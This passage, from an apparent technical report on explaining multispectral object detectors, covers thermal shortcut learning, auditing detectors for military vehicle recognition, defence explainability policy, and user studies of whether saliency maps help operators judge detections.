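| Halfway Fusion with Faster R-CNN | 75.9 | 13.2 |
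| Cross-modality Fusion Transformer | 84.1 | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty-Guided (the baseline) | 84.7 | 12.2 |
| Causal Mode Multiplexer | 87.8 | 57.1 |

With training on the KAIST dataset instead, the baseline scored 21.7 per cent on ROTX-MP and the Causal Mode Multiplexer 70.4.

The Multiplexer is a modified version of the baseline that tries to remove the thermal shortcut without any new training images.

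1. For each candidate region, calculate three outputs: *m* from the fused features, *r* from the visible features and *t* from the thermal features.
2. If *r* and *t* agree on whether there is a pedestrian, use the combined score log(σ(m) × σ(r) × σ(t)).
3. If they disagree, subtract the score that the thermal features would produce alone, with the other two outputs set to neutral values *m*\* and *r*\*:

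score = log(σ(m) × σ(r) × σ(t)) − log(σ(m\*) × σ(r\*) × σ(t))

The σ(t) terms cancel, so the thermal-only output no longer lowers the score for a person behind glass. Thermal information can still affect the score through the fused features, which the detector needs at night, when the visible output may miss the person. The change did little harm on ordinary images. On KAIST, the proportion of missed pedestrians, averaged over several false-alarm rates, rose from 5.1 to 5.9 per cent at night but fell slightly overall.

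The ROTX-MP images differ from the training images in other ways, including reflections in the glass and a camera on a tripod within 15 metres of the volunteers. Some of the baseline's fall from 84.7 to 12.2 per cent may come from these differences. A control set with the same people in the same places, but with the window open, would have shown how much. Even so, the Multiplexer scored 57.1 per cent, so a detector trained on the FLIR images can perform much better than the baseline in the new setting.

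In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the cue more directly. They trained a network on KAIST with the ordinary combined score and subtracted the thermal contribution only during testing. Average precision on ROTX-MP was 57.1 per cent, against 21.7 for the baseline, but the miss rate on ordinary KAIST images was also higher, at 27.3 per cent against 8.7. Together, these results are strong evidence that the missing heat signature was suppressing detections of people who were clearly visible in the colour image.

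*MSCoTDet* (2024), a later detector that also uses language models, reached 67.3 per cent on ROTX-MP after training on FLIR, well below the scores that detectors get on ordinary FLIR images.

A fused vehicle detector trained on DSIAC could learn the same shortcut, since the vehicles in that dataset are presumably always warm. To check, an auditor could simulate thermal crossover by fading the vehicle into the ground in the infrared image only. If the detection score drops sharply on scenes taken in clear daylight, the detector depends on the heat signature even when the vehicle is easy to see in the visible image.

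### A temperature channel that works better when scrambled

Adding a band can improve a detector's accuracy even if the detector does not use the pattern in that band. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported an example in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (October 2026). Their YOLOv8 detector finds people in thermal images from the FLIR dataset, which also supplies a calibrated temperature for every pixel. The median contrast between a person and the background was only 0.27 °C, and conversion to 8 bits can hide a difference that small.

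A first network proposed boxes. For each box, the software subtracted the average temperature of a surrounding ring from the average temperature inside, using rings of three widths. A second pass used these contrasts to adjust the evidence for "person". Zhang and colleagues then trained versions with altered contrasts, each with ten random seeds. The scores are mAP50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Extra channel | mAP50 |
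|---|---|
| None | 0.466 |
| Contrast from the 8-bit greyscale image | 0.463 |
| True temperature contrast, values shuffled within the target areas | 0.480 |
| True temperature contrast, average level removed | 0.483 |
| True temperature contrast | 0.485 |
| True temperature contrast, spatial pattern scrambled | 0.503 |
| Random values | 0.519 |

The true contrast beat the greyscale imitation by 0.022 (p = 0.0098), but the scrambled version beat the true one by 0.019 (p = 0.014), and random values did better still. The gain over the greyscale imitation is therefore weak evidence that calibrated temperatures help the detector find people.

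The scrambling treats the contrast map as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength, which sets how much coarse or fine detail the map contains, and a phase, which sets where the bright and dark parts fall. Zhang and colleagues kept the strengths and randomised the phases, so the scrambled map has the same amount of variation at each scale but its warm and cool patches are in the wrong places. The correct arrangement of temperatures was therefore not what helped the detector.

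An extra channel can help a detector even if the channel's pattern isn't useful. Random variation during training can act as regularisation because the network can't fit closely to the extra channel, so it may learn more robust features from the main image. The channel can also change how the detector ranks its boxes. Recall was between 37.4 and 37.9 per cent in all seven versions, which suggests that the higher mAP50 came from better ranking rather than from finding more people. However, the recall must have been measured on a shorter list of boxes than the mAP50, because average precision can't exceed recall on the same list.

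The six versions with a channel may also have improved partly because they were trained further. The version without a channel scored exactly the same for all ten seeds, so it was probably one fixed network. But extra training could not explain the differences among the six. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to destroying spatial structure, which describes the pattern in their results but does not identify a mechanism.

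They repeated the experiment on FLAME 3, a wildfire dataset with a median contrast of 42 °C. Scrambling again improved the result by 0.006, but the difference was not significant across eight seeds (p = 0.078).

In a test on 200 images, the true channel raised the top detection score by 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for random values, even though random values gave the better mAP50. A band's effect on confidence can therefore differ greatly from its effect on accuracy, so the auditor has to say which one a band's share refers to.

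These versions are separately trained networks, so to find out whether the true-contrast detector uses the temperature pattern, an auditor would have to scramble its infrared channel only at test time. The training comparison is still useful for checking a supplier's claim that accuracy rose because the detector "sees heat". If a version trained with a scrambled infrared band improves just as much, the rise in accuracy does not support that claim.

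### Which body attributes networks encode in each band

The same internal features may also carry different information in different bands. *AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in SemReID, a network that recognises individual people from images of their bodies, so the results concern recognising people rather than detecting vehicles.

The study estimated the mutual information between the network's features and each of five attributes: body mass index, age, gender, pitch (up or down viewing angle) and yaw (left or right viewing angle). Mutual information measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the attribute, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The images came from a collection covering 251 people in visible light and in short-wave, mid-wave and long-wave infrared.

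In all four bands, the network encoded BMI and pitch most strongly, followed by yaw, age and, far behind, gender. This was true even when it had trained only on visible images. The bands differed mainly in the early layers. Information about BMI and pitch rose fastest in MWIR and started lowest in LWIR, but by the late layers the network encoded both strongly in every band. Further training on all four bands made the layer-by-layer patterns more alike across bands, with the largest improvement in LWIR.

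Pal and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on body structure, which is available in every band, but their measurements support a weaker claim. Each person has one BMI, so any features that identify the person also reveal the BMI, whether or not the network responds to body shape. The mutual information for gender can be at most 0.69 nats because it was a yes-or-no attribute, while BMI and pitch reached about 2 to 2.5 nats. The pose labels were also estimates, and when the software failed on a mid- or long-wave frame, the team copied the angles from the short-wave camera.

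An auditor could use the same measure, mutual information, on a vehicle detector, with viewing angle, distance and engine state as the attributes. For the DSIAC videos, viewing angle is a better choice than distance because it changes throughout each video, while distance is fixed. High mutual information would still not show that the detections depend on the angle.

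## What explanations do for operators and acceptance testers

An operator has seconds to accept or reject one box on a screen, whereas an acceptance tester has weeks to decide whether a detector is fit for a particular use, and can run it on thousands of masked images or edit a suspected cue and try again. An explanation map that helps the tester discover that the detector relies on hot exhausts may not help the operator decide whether a particular hot patch is a tank.

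### What official rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for technology and data that are transparent, auditable and "explainable by relevant personnel". Staff must therefore be able to explain the technology, but the software need not explain each detection. The requirement also varies with the consequences of an unintended engagement. A developer could argue that good documentation and training satisfy it.

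The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It must also give feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen with a box labelled "T72, 0.87" could meet these requirements without showing why the detector chose that label.

The directive applies to weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, so it appears not to cover a detector on an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The department's ethical principles for AI are broader. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates.

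This wording may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update has to be consistent with the memorandum's policy, which calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Explainability is not on that list, so the department could keep or drop the clause without contradicting the memorandum. It is unclear from public reporting whether a new version exists or what became of the clause. Anyone citing the 2023 text should check it against the current directive. The law requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

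Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried and told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons. In the same article, a defence official said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. That makes it more important for operators to know when a detector is likely to be wrong.

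JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements ethical principles from 2022. One requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways to achieve this. NATO's 2021 principle of "explainability and traceability" calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods and procedures. Words such as "appropriately" and "relevant" leave each programme to decide who has to understand what.

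The 2023 directive tells the Pentagon's research under secretary and its Chief Digital and AI Officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". The officer's staff have struggled with the wider programme. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, found 29 of 64 planned responsible-AI efforts unfinished in April 2026. The responsible-AI team had filled three of its ten posts in February. The June memorandum also ordered standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October, but officials will review these first and some may not become public.

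*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The committee's version would require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic", though the bill's passage was uncertain that summer. For a neural network, the data (the input image, the software version and the raw scores of the candidate boxes) are easy to record, but the "logic" is harder. Saving an attribution map would preserve only one method's estimate of the logic, whereas saving the exact input and weights would let an investigator apply several methods later.

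### What a tester can learn from maps

JATIC, the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, treats explanation as one part of a wider test. Its XAITK-Saliency tool makes attribution maps, while its other tools look for problems in datasets, simulate blur and bad weather, and measure resistance to deliberate attacks. A tester might use accuracy results to find a weakness, attribution maps to suggest its cause, and edited images to check that suggestion.

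The small set of images a tester chooses to map should include correct detections for comparison, as well as mistakes and disagreements between detectors. Maps that highlight the road in eight out of ten false alarms mean little if they also highlight it in eight out of ten correct detections.

A random sample helps find common problems. If a shortcut drives one detection in ten, 30 random detections from separate videos have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that it drives. If it drives one in fifty, the chance is only 45 per cent. The tester also has to recognise the shortcut when the map shows it.

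People can use explanations to spot a shortcut when it is a visible object or region. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 students with machine-learning training. The two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. They then showed the students the same predictions with LIME maps.

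| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is encouraging for testers, but the experiment was an easy case. Snow is simple to see and name, and the examples exposed the problem. Infrared cues that overlap on a small vehicle would be harder to tell apart. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the predictions a second time without maps.

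In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Julius Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers and decide whether dog-breed classifiers, some with deliberate defects, were ready to sell. The participants relied mostly on the predicted labels and failed to identify the defective classifiers from the attribution maps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks with known shortcuts and found that explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially when the shortcut was a subtle cue such as a slight background blur. Some maps also suggested a shortcut that the network did not use.

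Testers of infrared detectors face the same difficulty with cues such as warm ground or the sensor's fixed-pattern noise. It therefore helps to list possible cues before making any maps, and to include a detector with a planted shortcut among those under test. If the testers can't identify the planted shortcut, their failure to find one in the supplier's detector is not reassuring.

People comparing two detectors may also prefer the one with the tidier map. In the original Grad-CAM study, 54 online workers compared two image classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated the classifiers' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so the workers favoured the better network without seeing its accuracy. But both methods'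 maps later stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so the workers may have been responding to something other than what the networks had learned.

A fairer comparison uses the same images, masks and fill for both detectors, and reports changes in score instead of colours. If covering the road lowers one detector's raw T72 score by 1.5 and the other's by 0.1, the tester has a specific difference to investigate. The detectors' raw scores may be on different scales, so the tester should also report each change as a share of the change caused by covering the whole vehicle.

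### What an audit report should record

Another person should be able to repeat the analysis and see which part of the conclusion each test supports. The entries below are for an imaginary audit of a detector that confuses SUVs with BTR70s.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Detector | Exact weights file, and confirmation that the delivered version returns the same boxes |
| Question | Why does it label some side-on SUVs as BTR70s? |
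| Images | 40 errors and 40 correct detections from 36 night-time videos, at 1,000 to 2,000 metres, with the rule used to choose them |
| Explained output | Raw BTR70 score of one candidate box, before non-maximum suppression |
| Method and settings | D-RISE with the class score included, 2,000 masks, 5-pixel cells, local background fill, random seed 7, masks applied after gain control |
| Checks | Map changed when the weights were randomised; deletion beat a brightness order in 29 of 36 videos |
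| Intervention | Cooling the bonnet lowered the score by 1.5 on average; an equal edit to the doors lowered it by 0.4 |
| Untested conditions | Daylight, cold engines, other terrain, distances above 2,000 metres |
| Decision | Collect more SUV images and repeat the test before approving use against BTR70s |

The report should include the methods and images that gave unclear results. If an auditor tries five attribution methods and reports only the one that highlights the bonnet, the reader can't tell that the other four highlighted something else. Similarly, an edit that lowered the score in 20 videos and raised it in 16 should be described differently from one that lowered it in all 36.

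The list of untested conditions also helps show when the finding no longer applies. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense directive requires a new review if the algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially. It also provides for monitoring to identify changes that need more testing. If an audit shows that a detector depends on warm engines, a new mission to find parked vehicles is a substantial change for that detector, even on the same terrain with the same camera.

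### Do maps help people judge a single detection?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the largest set of experiments on this question between 2017 and 2021. About 12,700 people took part, most of them online. David Gunning and colleagues summarised the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. These findings come from many kinds of system, so they do not show that a heatmap would help someone check an infrared detection.

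Experiments with image classifiers have produced less favourable results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to study examples of a network's behaviour and predict its output for new images. People shown saliency maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without them. The maps helped people notice some of the features the network used, but did little to help them predict its output.

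*HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether nearly 1,000 people could use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. In one task they saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose one of the classes. The explanations came from Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to interpret. Participants tended to believe predictions even when they were wrong, and the explanations for right and wrong predictions were too similar for them to tell the two apart reliably.

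Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) compared attribution maps with other kinds of help in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*. Their 320 lay participants and 11 experts decided whether to accept a classifier's labels. Maps were no more effective than similar images from the training set. When the task was to distinguish breeds of dog, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. Telling a BTR70 from a BRDM2 is more like that task than like telling a dog from a car. The maps' scores on automatic tests also correlated poorly with people's performance, so a good pointing-game result can't replace a trial with operators.

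People may not notice when a saliency map is meaningless. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Eric Chu, Deb Roy and Jacob Andreas asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces with help from a model. The model's predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations made no significant difference to their accuracy or trust, whether the explanations came from a good model, a bad model or a random process.

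Most of these participants were not professionals, but a study of 457 hospital clinicians had a similar result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave them case descriptions with chest X-rays and asked them to diagnose the cause of breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Each clinician also saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. A biased model might, for example, always predict pneumonia in patients over a certain age. A random subset of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions.

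| Help given | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which gave the clinicians a chance to notice the problem. Showing the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. This study is probably the best available comparison for an operator using a detector that relies on a shortcut, because the participants were trained to read the images. They also had more time than an operator might.

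Average accuracy can hide the danger. Suppose an operator checks 100 detections, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right detections accepted | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong detections accepted | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 87 | 90 |

In this invented example, the maps improve the operator's overall accuracy but double the number of false targets accepted, because the operator has become more willing to agree with the detector. A trial must therefore report the operator's results on correct and false detections separately, and include enough false detections to measure how often the operator accepts them.

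An older military experiment suggests that verbal explanations can have the same effect. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked university students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, students trusted it and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust. The task was close to an operator's, although the aid was not a neural network and the explanation was not a map. Telling operators that a detector "sometimes mistakes warm rocks for vehicles" might therefore make them more comfortable with it without making them check more carefully for rocks.

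### Explanations on demand

One way to avoid cluttering the screen is to show an explanation only when the operator asks for it. The software then has to produce the saliency map within seconds, which rules out D-RISE with thousands of masks. ODAM is fast enough, but it works only if the version of the network on the drone still provides gradients.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think more carefully about an AI's suggestions, with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for pictured meals. One design showed the AI's suggestion and explanation only if participants clicked for them, and the others made participants decide for themselves first or wait. Taken together, the three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, but people liked the most effective designs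 least.

The on-demand version in that study hid the suggestion as well as the explanation. A detector's display would normally hide only the map, so the operator would see the box and label before deciding whether to ask for it, and the benefit might be smaller. Operators are also likely to ask for maps of detections they doubt. They may not ask about a confident false alarm that looks like a tank, and they can't ask about a missed vehicle because there is no box to click on.

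The argument for giving operators maps is strongest when a map lets them confirm an error quickly. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze alone. A map could help in this way if it showed that a "tank" detection relied entirely on a campfire beside an empty track, since the operator can see the fire. If the map just highlights a warm blob inside the box, the operator has nothing new to check, and a closer view or an image in another band would often be more useful.

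Wood argues that soldiers should learn a system's limits by training with it, and explanations could support this in a simpler way. The tester could find the cue, confirm it by intervention and turn it into a training rule, such as "do not rely on this detector to find vehicles that have been parked overnight". The operator would not have to interpret a heatmap under pressure. Dzindolet and colleagues' result is a reason to also test whether the rule makes operators search more carefully when vehicles are likely to be cold.

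A trial could compare four groups of trained operators: one with boxes alone, one with boxes and maps, one with boxes and maps taken from unrelated detections, and one with boxes and a written rule about the detector's weaknesses. All would see the same infrared detections under the same time limit, including some errors caused by a known shortcut. If the real maps helped operators reject false targets no more than the unrelated ones did, any extra confidence they gave would be unjustified.
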